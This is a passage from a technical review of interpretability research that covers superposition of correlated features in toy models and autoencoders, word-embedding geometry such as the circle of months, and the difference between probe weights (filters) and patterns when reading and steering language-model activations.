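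The overall patterns are more reliable than the score of any one pair. Similar patterns appeared in SAEs for images of digits and in publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. But when Costa and Tolooshams retrained their tied SAEs with different random seeds, only 3–25% of latents, depending on the design, had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Most pairs in one SAE therefore have no close equivalent in another SAE trained on the same network.

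## How correlated features are arranged when they share dimensions

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which feature directions overlap after training depends partly on which features occur together. Researchers study this in small networks trained on features they supply, so they know the weight matrix W and every feature value.

### Toy models with independent and correlated features

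In the 2022 experiments that shaped later work, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass n features through a smaller number of dimensions m and then rebuild them:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The same vector wᵢ writes feature i into h and reads it out, and b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error of f̂, weighted by the importance of each feature.

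Without the ReLU, the network gave the m most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, no matter how rare the features were. With the ReLU, it stored more than m features once they were rare enough. Some pairs of features shared a dimension by having opposite directions, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂.

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, five equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the two small positive ones. For a feature with value 1, vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 give a reading of 1 for that feature and 0 for the other four. However, the bias shrinks weaker signals too much, and two features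 present at once still interfere with each other. In larger networks, the features split into small groups, such as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, and each group is perpendicular to the others. The researchers suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model.

"Toy Models of Superposition" then introduced correlations between features. In a correlated group, all features were zero or nonzero together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. In an anti-correlated group, at most one feature was nonzero at a time. Anti-correlated features tended to take opposite directions, which causes little interference because they are never active together. Correlated features took perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. In a larger network with two correlated groups, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular even though the whole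 network was in superposition.

When fewer dimensions were available, correlated features moved close together. Six features in three correlated pairs, sharing two dimensions, formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged into a single direction that represented the sum of the two features, and the difference between them was lost. Principal component analysis (PCA) would do the same. It keeps only the first few principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA better for strongly correlated features and superposition better for rare ones.

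### Interference between two features in one dimension

Prieto and colleagues use the readout formula to explain how interference can help instead of merely adding noise. When the same vector writes and reads feature i, and a bias and a ReLU follow, the formula becomes

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the other features carry no information about feature i, the network does best by keeping the length of wᵢ at about 1 and suppressing the sum. If they do carry such information, the sum can contribute to the estimate of feature i.

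For example, two features, each either 0 or 1, can share one dimension in a network with zero bias. The network can give both features the same direction, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, or opposite directions, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

| Features present | Estimates, same direction | Squared error | Estimates, opposite directions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| Only the first | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
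| Only the second | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When two features share a direction, each contributes only half of its own estimate. If both are present, interference from the other feature supplies the missing half and both estimates are exact. If only one is present, its estimate is too low and the absent feature is wrongly estimated at 0.5. Features in opposite directions have the reverse problem, with errors when both are present.

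The better arrangement depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, and when one is present, the other is also present with probability c. The average error is p(1 − c) if the features share a direction and 2pc if they have opposite directions, so sharing a direction gives a lower error when c exceeds one third. For rare features, c is close to the phi coefficient. Storing only one feature and always estimating the other as 0 gives an error of p, which is never lower than the error from sharing a direction.

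A positive overlap doesn't prove that two features are correlated. If the features are independent, c equals p, so the common direction is still better when each feature is present more than a third of the time. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result by Tom McGrath for the original toy model without biases, in which two common and important features can align near 1/√2 even though they are independent.

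The 2026 paper *Spectral Superposition* proposes distinguishing two sources of overlap between features: structural interference, in which a model makes features share dimensions because they are related, and incidental interference. In its example, features for the moves of a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for the sides of a coin, but the two sets do not interfere with each other.

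### Principal components and the size of the weights

The argument extends to any number of features. Without a ReLU, the best network multiplies f by a matrix P = WᵀW that projects it onto the first m principal components of the features. (The bias takes care of the averages.) If the features vary in only m dimensions, because correlations tie them together, the projection changes nothing and f̂ = f. Subtracting the signal from both sides of the readout formula then gives

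interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

On every input, the interference is proportional to the feature's own value, so there is no interference to filter out when the feature is zero.

If twelve features follow a cosine wave over the year, with feature k equal to cos(θ − 2πk/12) at season θ, their values vary in only two dimensions. Projecting onto those dimensions places the feature directions at equal steps around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. The reconstruction is exact, although five sixths of each feature's reconstructed value comes from the other eleven features.

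Real features are never correlated this perfectly. When they vary in more than m dimensions, the average error of the projection equals the total variance along the components it discards. Helpful interference, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference, therefore works well when a few components account for most of the variance. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress some of the remaining errors, so one network can use both mechanisms.

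The two mechanisms also need weights of different sizes. Filtering requires each feature direction to have a length of about 1, so the sum of all squared weights is roughly the number of features d. For a projection onto m dimensions, the sum is exactly m. In the example with two features, the sums are 2 for opposite directions and 1 for the common direction. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, they would be about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large squared weights, therefore favours the projection, even in a network with a ReLU.

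Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths, with and without a ReLU, on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle and activated each feature with a probability that was highest near that point. Up to five dimensions, both kinds of autoencoder placed the features in a circle. From six dimensions, the ones with a ReLU arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. Six is also the smallest width at which six opposite pairs can be mutually perpendicular. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and the correlations no longer showed in the weights.

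The earlier toy models had not revealed this regime because every principal component carried substantial variance, so a projection merged correlated pairs into indistinguishable points. Cyclic correlations give each feature its own angle on the circle, so the features can share two dimensions and remain distinct. Data with correlations shaped like a sphere or a figure of eight gave similar results, with the two kinds of network matching at two and three dimensions and diverging at larger widths.

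### A bag-of-words autoencoder

Prieto and colleagues used the presence of words in text as features, so that the features would be known and their correlations realistic. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each sample recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, but not their order or how often each occurred. They trained autoencoders of the same design as in the toy models on about 1.6 million such samples. Each word's feature direction is the matching column of W.

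In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. The same circle appeared in the raw data, because January occurs with December and February more often than with August. Seasonal words pointed towards their months, with "Christmas" near "December". No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered the month features with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, and use "non-linear superposition" for cases where only a non-linear decoder can recover a feature to the required accuracy.

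A linear decoder can score well by cancelling the overlap between features, as the corrected readouts h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂ do in the earlier example, so a high score does not show that interference helps. A better test is to compare how well the autoencoder rebuilds a word in its normal context and with every other word set to zero. If interference were only noise, the autoencoder would rebuild words best when the others were set to zero.

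By contrast, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary samples and close to zero in isolation. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept its false reading low. The reconstructed value for "Christmas" was only 0.2 in isolation, where the correct value is 1, and context again helped in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears next to words such as "barometric", context helped in every sample.

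The bias that prevents false readings in normal contexts makes estimates less accurate in unusual ones, because it also shrinks the estimate for a word that appears without the words that usually accompany it. A monitor that used the "Beatles" direction would partly measure the topic of the text.

In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its score was at least 0.5. By that standard, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because the autoencoder rebuilt most of them too poorly. These counts do not measure how many words benefit from interference, because a frequent word with a direction almost to itself would also pass the linear test, and "Beatles" benefits from its context but still relies on the ReLU.

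Related words, such as sports, verbs and proper names, also formed clusters. Such clusters are familiar from language models and are hard to explain if networks always minimise overlap. The clusters were distinct in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and distinct again with 800 dimensions and weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Groups of words lost their structure at different widths. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, still overlapped and were arranged in numerical order.

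Words that the autoencoder could hardly recover, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered with related words. In the smallest autoencoder, the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Finding a feature's direction near those of related features therefore does not show that the feature can be recovered. The autoencoder may have learned only the word's topic.

Longer text samples contain more words and have stronger shared structure, so fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance and a linear map can reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. Sample length affects this geometry for the same reason it affects co-activation scores.

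Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a second collection of web text and in a small two-layer transformer. However, they trained the transformer to list every word that had appeared so far, which rewards storing a bag of words much more directly than next-word prediction does.

The autoencoder leaves out most of what a language model does. Its features are words that are present or absent, and it only stores them, whereas a language model's layers also compute new features from old ones. It must rebuild all 10,000 words, while a language model can discard whatever doesn't help its predictions. It also uses the same vectors to write and read features, so it can't correct for overlap as the untied SAEs in the study of effective interference did. Prieto and colleagues have no general rule for when a network will use constructive interference and when it will filter.

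### Word embeddings and pointwise mutual information

The link between co-occurrence and geometry has a longer history in word embeddings. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg derived what the program word2vec computes. The version they analysed learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as the current word and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. Training raises the inner product x of a word vector and a context vector when the pair occurs in the text, and lowers it for k randomly drawn pairs per real pair.

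Let n_wc be the number of times that word w occurs with context c, n_w and n_c their separate counts, and N the total number of pairs. The part of the training objective that depends on x is

n_wc log s(x) + k (n_w n_c / N) log s(−x), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At the maximum, the derivative is zero, so n_wc s(−x) = k (n_w n_c / N) s(x). Since s(x)/s(−x) = eˣ, it follows that

x = log( N n_wc / (n_w n_c) ) − log k

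The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the word and its context, using the natural logarithm. With k = 5, a pair that occurs together five times as often as chance predicts has an inner product of zero. The derivation assumes enough dimensions to set every inner product independently. With fewer, word2vec only approximates these values, more closely for frequent pairs. The result is for a word vector and a context vector, so it does not directly give the overlap between two word vectors.

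In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) connect this result to the circle of months. They use a measure similar to pointwise mutual information that stays between −2 and 2, even for words that never occur together. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest patterns in the table of these values, much as PCA keeps the strongest components of a covariance matrix. If the value for two months depends only on the number of months between them, the strongest patterns across the calendar are a cosine wave and a sine wave with a period of one year. Month t then has the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), multiplied by a common factor, so the twelve months lie on a circle. Waves with shorter periods add ripples in further dimensions. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same reasoning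 predicts an open curve. They found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of large language models.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The months still formed a circle in the right order in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The rest of the vocabulary still determines where each month belongs, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The overlap between two features can therefore reflect what each has in common with third features, even if the two never occur together.

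*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from circles to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur together changes little when both are transposed or mirrored in pitch, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of the co-occurrence structure. The chord embeddings have the geometry this symmetry predicts. The paper also recovers approximate positions of stars and other celestial objects from how often their names occur together in text, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the estimated and true directions in the sky.

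### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Networks also develop circles and maps when no two inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues, for example, studied the well-known case of modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They trained a network to add two integers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of integers occurred only once in the data, so no two integers appeared together more often than any others. The learned vectors for the integers still formed circles.

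Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is the case, such as whether a text contains the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. The directions of several such features need not form a pattern, and Prieto and colleagues attribute any pattern to the features being correlated and having too few dimensions. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear readout returns approximately that number. If two directions in a network store the cosine and sine of an angle, inputs with different angles lie on a circle in the plane of those directions, whether or not any feature is in superposition.

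The circles in modular addition are of the second kind. A network can turn each integer into an angle and add the angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which requires the cosine and sine of each angle as numbers. A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself.

The second experiment used the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Given two cities, a network had to classify the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass points. Again, no pair occurred more than once. Prieto and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict coordinates from the vectors of some of the cities. On cities not used in the fitting, its predictions had an average R² of 0.98.

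To test whether the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that carried the coordinates, or the cosines and sines, and replaced the rest of each vector with its average. They then replaced the part along those directions with its average and kept the rest.

| | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.9% | 100% |
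| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Removing more than 90% of the dimensions lowered accuracy by about five or six percentage points, while removing the few others destroyed most of the performance. Random guessing would score 12.5% on eight equally likely directions and 0.9% on 113 possible sums. The discarded dimensions still had some effect, since the training loss for modular addition rose from 0.0001 to 0.16 without them.

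Value-coding features fit the additive model h = Wf less well than presence-coding ones. Doubling the value of "is in French" can mean a stronger signal for the same property, but doubling a stored cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number greater than 1, which isn't the cosine of any angle. An SAE trained on such activations may split one value among several latents, each covering part of its range.

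Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how the features occur together. If it does, as with the circle of months, they attribute the shape to correlated features in superposition, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, they attribute it to value-coding. The experiment that deleted co-occurrences complicates this test, because the months still formed a circle when no two of them ever occurred together. A researcher would also have to look at what the months share with the rest of the vocabulary.

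A match with co-occurrence does not rule out value-coding either. Karkada and colleagues show that linear probes can read historical years from word embeddings trained only on co-occurrence counts, and that the same holds in theory for positions on a map. Language models can also use such geometry, for example to work out which month comes five months after November. The months in a language model may therefore form a circle because of the statistics of text and still be used as numbers in a calculation. Testing whether they are requires an intervention like the one on the city map.

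### Agreement between independently trained networks

If correlations in the data determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at the same arrangement. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small networks that had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. Each network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the class vectors had to overlap.

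The inputs came in three versions. In the first, they were all independent. In the second, each class had a partner, and an input for one class was active whenever the matching input for its partner was. In the third, the probability of activity followed a wave around the whole list of classes, so neighbours in the list were often active together. For each version and size, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks, calculated the cosine between every pair of class vectors in each network, and correlated the cosines between networks. A score of 1 means the same classes are close together, and the same classes far apart, in both networks. Rotating a network's whole space does not change the score. The table gives averages over the 45 pairs of networks.

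| Correlation of the inputs | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Between partners | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Around the whole list | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Pairing the classes directly constrains only 3 of the 15 cosines with six classes, and 45 of the 4,005 with ninety. This may be why agreement in the second row falls as the number of classes grows. A wave around the whole list relates every class to every other, and its agreement stays high at all three sizes.

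Yao and colleagues say that angles should recur across training runs before anyone draws general conclusions from them. Given these results, angles between independent features may fail that test even when every network solves the task, because many arrangements work equally well. Angles between correlated features can recur because all the networks learned from the same data, so passing the test does not show that later layers use those angles.

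## What a linear probe finds when features are correlated

Researchers can read the feature directions of a toy network from its weights. In a trained language model, they have to estimate the directions, often by fitting a linear probe and treating its weight vector as the direction of the labelled feature. But the best vector for reading a feature usually differs from the vector along which the activations move when the feature changes. The size of the difference depends on the correlations among the activations.

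### The weights of a least-squares probe

The easiest probe to analyse is the least-squares probe. It predicts a label y as v·h + b, with v and b chosen to minimise the average squared error E[(v·h + b − y)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[y] − v·E[h]. Doing the same for v gives Σv = Cov(h, y), so

v = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each unit with the label. The inverse of Σ corrects for everything that makes the units vary together, including features that have nothing to do with the label.

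In the additive model h = Wf, this correction can remove the effect of correlations between features. Suppose that the label is the value of the first feature, that there are as many features as units, and that their directions are linearly independent. Then Σ = W Cov(f) Wᵀ, and Cov(h, f₁) is the first column of W Cov(f). Cov(f) cancels in the product Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, f₁), so the probe's weights are the first row of W⁻¹. For two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the weights are (1, −0.75), the same as the corrected readout from before, whatever the correlation between the features, as long as it is not perfect.

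When the units are noisy, correlation between features changes the probe's weights. Suppose "is in French" has direction (1, 0), "mentions Paris" has direction (0, 1), both have variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8. The first unit also carries independent noise with variance 0.5. The units then have variances of 1.5 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and their covariances with the French label are 1 and 0.8. The formula gives weights of about (0.42, 0.47). The probe for French relies more on the Paris unit than on the French one because the Paris unit has no noise and carries nearly the same information. Having more features than units has a similar effect, because the features that a linear readout cannot cancel act as noise.

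### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when decoding mental states from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between a filter and a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, as a probe does. A pattern describes the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each measurement. In neural network terms, the filter is a readout vector, and the pattern is an estimate of the feature direction.

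Their simplest example has two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

where s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as a heartbeat. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The least-squares formula gives the same answer whatever the variances of s and d, if they are uncorrelated. The second channel contains no signal at all, yet its weight is as large as that of the first. Anyone who read the weights as a map of where the signal is would be wrong about half of the channels.

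The difference between the probe's weight vector and the pattern also matters for steering. The direction of the signal s is (1, 0) and the direction of the distractor d is (1, 1). The weight vector is (1, −1), which equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activations raises the signal by 2 and lowers the distractor by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises only the signal, by 1.

A channel that is uninformative on its own can even receive the larger weight. In a second example, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs between them. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

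Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is

a = Σv / Var(v·h) = Cov(h, v·h) / Var(v·h)

which is the covariance of each unit with the probe's reading, divided by the variance of the reading. For a least-squares probe, Σv is simply Cov(h, y). The direction of the pattern can therefore be computed one unit at a time from the labels, without fitting a probe.

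They tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The resulting patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, while the weights of three logistic classifiers correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76. The classifiers also gave large weights to an area that contained only the distractor, and they did this consistently across simulations. A significance test would have found these weights significant, so statistical significance does not show that a heavily weighted unit carries the feature.

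### With a yes-or-no label, the pattern is a difference of means

Many probes have a binary label, such as whether a text is in French. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that the pattern then equals the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Let y be 1 for a fraction p of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activation vectors of the two groups. Then

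Cov(h, y) = E[hy] − E[h]E[y] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The variance of y is p(1 − p), so dividing by it leaves μ₁ − μ₀. Steering a model with a difference of means therefore uses the pattern, while steering with a probe's weights uses the filter.

Logistic probes are more common than least-squares probes for binary labels. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix C, the ideal logistic weights are C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. A least-squares probe points in the same direction.

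Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector, patterns and filters, in image classifiers. In one experiment, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin image dataset, so that a network could learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They also created pairs of images that differed only in the timestamp, and took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets with artificial concepts, patterns were closer to the true direction, while filters separated the classes better. The first result follows partly from how the true direction was defined, because if the timestamps are independent of everything else in the images, a difference of class means estimates the average change within the pairs.

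To test whether either vector could help remove the shortcut, Pahde and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the estimated timestamp direction. They then measured how much the network still relied on the timestamp, using an attribution method that assigns each part of an image a share of the output. The timestamp's share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter. In two other network designs, the pattern lowered the share by just two or three percentage points.

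### What a pattern leaves mixed

A pattern removes the effect of distractors that are uncorrelated with the feature, but not the effect of features that occur together with it. In the additive model, the pattern for feature 1 is

a = w₁ + Σ_{j≠1} wⱼ Cov(fⱼ, f₁) / Var(f₁)

so it includes a share of the direction of every correlated feature. The table shows the filter and the pattern for the first of two features with variance 1 and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), without noise.

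| Correlation of the features | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | (1, −0.75) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| 0 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.75) | (1.3, 0.4) |

The filter depends on how the features' directions overlap but not on how often the features occur together. The pattern equals the true direction when the features are uncorrelated, even if their directions overlap, but differs from it when they are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, steering along the pattern raises the second feature half as much as the first.

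Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither patterns nor filters can separate correlated signals. They still consider patterns interpretable, because a channel appears in a pattern only if its activity is statistically related to the signal. Most people who steer a model want a stronger property than this, since a statistical relation in the data does not mean that changing one feature should change the other.

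Mauri and colleagues raise a different objection, that the pattern depends on the probe's weights only through its readings v·h. Two probes that give the same readings therefore have the same pattern, even if they use different units. To show this, they trained two linear models to predict people's ages from brain scans. One could use only a box around the brain's ventricles, and the other only one hemisphere. Both had average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked much alike and covered large areas that the models never used.

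A pattern therefore describes the data rather than the probe. Finding out which units a monitor uses, for example to learn whether damage to one would disable it, requires looking at the weights.

### Weights and patterns in 150 probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much filters and patterns differ in the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded activation vectors while the models reasoned step by step about questions from 25 tasks. They then copied each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the answer was correct. They fitted one logistic probe per task at each of three layers in each model, for a total of 150 probes.

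| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five fits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of five fits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cosine in the first row would be exactly 1, as a mathematical identity, for least-squares probes without a penalty, and the penalised logistic probes come close to that. The second row is more informative. It shows that the typical angle between the vector that best predicts the label and the vector along which the classes differ was 73 degrees in Llama and 77 degrees in Qwen.

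These angles depend on the coordinates. After whitening, Σ is the identity matrix and the two vectors are parallel. A cosine of 0.30 therefore measures how strongly the units correlate, and how much their variances differ, in the model's own coordinates.

The last two rows of the table show how stable the vectors are. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions for each task into five parts, fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different part each time, and compared the two most dissimilar results. The weights changed noticeably, but the pattern hardly changed, and the difference of means was just as stable. Any two fits shared three quarters of their training questions, so all the vectors would probably vary more if the probes were fitted again on entirely new questions.

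A direction can be stable without being useful for steering. Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question from the average of its successful vectors minus half the average of its unsuccessful ones. Turning the model's activation vector towards this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, although building the direction required knowing the correct answer. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

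### Why low-variance directions dominate unregularised probes

The inverse covariance matrix also makes probes sensitive to chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies this in least-squares probes with and without a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by adding λ‖v‖² to the total squared error over n inputs.

Its effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations. Activations along different components are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each one. If component i has variance sᵢ² and covariance cᵢ with the target, its weight is

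cᵢ / (sᵢ² + λ/n)

Setting λ to zero gives the unregularised probe.

In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about sᵢs_y/√n, where s_y is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, dividing this covariance by sᵢ² gives a typical weight of s_y/(sᵢ√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance approaches zero.

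Suppose there are 8,000 inputs and a target with variance 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a true covariance of 1 with the target. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target.

| | Chance or true covariance | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related component | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated component | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

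Without a penalty, the unrelated component has more than four times the weight of the related one. This hardly changes the probe's output, because activations vary so little along that component, but it largely determines the weight vector's direction. Thousands of such components can also make a probe look accurate on its training data. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 inputs, a least-squares fit to pure noise explains about half the variance.

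### Reading well and steering badly

Emneby and colleagues tested whether this affects interventions in two models. One was a small transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, so the correct output after any change in these probabilities is known. The other was Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999.

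In Llama, they took the activation vectors for two people and replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's decade. They scored each direction by the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's, measured in decades. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until such replacements have the desired effect.

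| | Small transformer, reading error | Small transformer, intervention error | Llama-2-7B, reading error | Llama-2-7B, intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Directly optimised direction | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unregularised probe had the lowest reading error in both models, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect. In Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved this error to 7.1, which still corresponds to a typical miss of 2.7 decades. The ridge probe's direction was 26 degrees from the directly optimised direction, compared with 85 degrees for the unregularised probe.

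Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the prompts, the unregularised probe had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. In the small transformer, however, the unregularised probe estimated the probabilities about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe on new sequences. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the small covariances come from. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the probe's squared weight, and that variance may be little more than rounding error.

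The interventions along the unregularised direction were also very small. In Llama, activations had a standard deviation of 0.14 along that direction and 1.96 along the ridge probe's, so exchanging values between two people changed the activations far less along the unregularised direction. The experiment shows that natural variation along this direction does not affect the predicted decade, but a much larger change might. Emneby and colleagues avoided larger changes because activations that never occur naturally can make the model behave in ways it normally doesn't.

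### How large the penalty should be

As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights turn from the filter towards the pattern, whose direction is Cov(h, y). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a similar family for binary labels, with the best linear classifier at one end and the difference of means at the other. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses another family that connects the two. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background correlates with the type of bird, its results improved steadily as the probe moved towards the pattern.

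In Llama-2-7B, the intervention error fell as the penalty increased, reached a minimum, and then rose again, so an intermediate penalty gave the best direction. Chance covariances may explain the rise. The largest principal component had a variance of 25,570, so in a sample of 8,000 its chance covariance with the target would be about 1.8. A component with a variance of 3.83, the same as the ridge probe's direction, cannot have a covariance with the target above 1.96, even if it predicts the target perfectly. An estimated pattern can therefore contain a lot of noise from high-variance components, just as an estimated filter can contain a lot from low-variance ones.

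Choosing a penalty in between is harder without an intervention to test it. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and selected the one with the lowest intervention error, so their results show that one of the candidates was a good direction, but not that a researcher with only labels would have found it. They used the same data to select the penalty and report the error, so the ridge results look slightly better than they would on new data. The theory covers least-squares probes for numerical targets, while most probes in practice are logistic. The experiments cover one language model and one small transformer. The theory shows only that unregularised probes are prone to a particular error, and does not guarantee that a ridge probe finds a direction the model uses.

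### Sparse probes and the search for single neurons

Researchers who want a short list of units instead of a direction often use an L1 penalty. It adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the error and sets most weights to exactly zero. When units are correlated, chance can determine which ones stay on the list.

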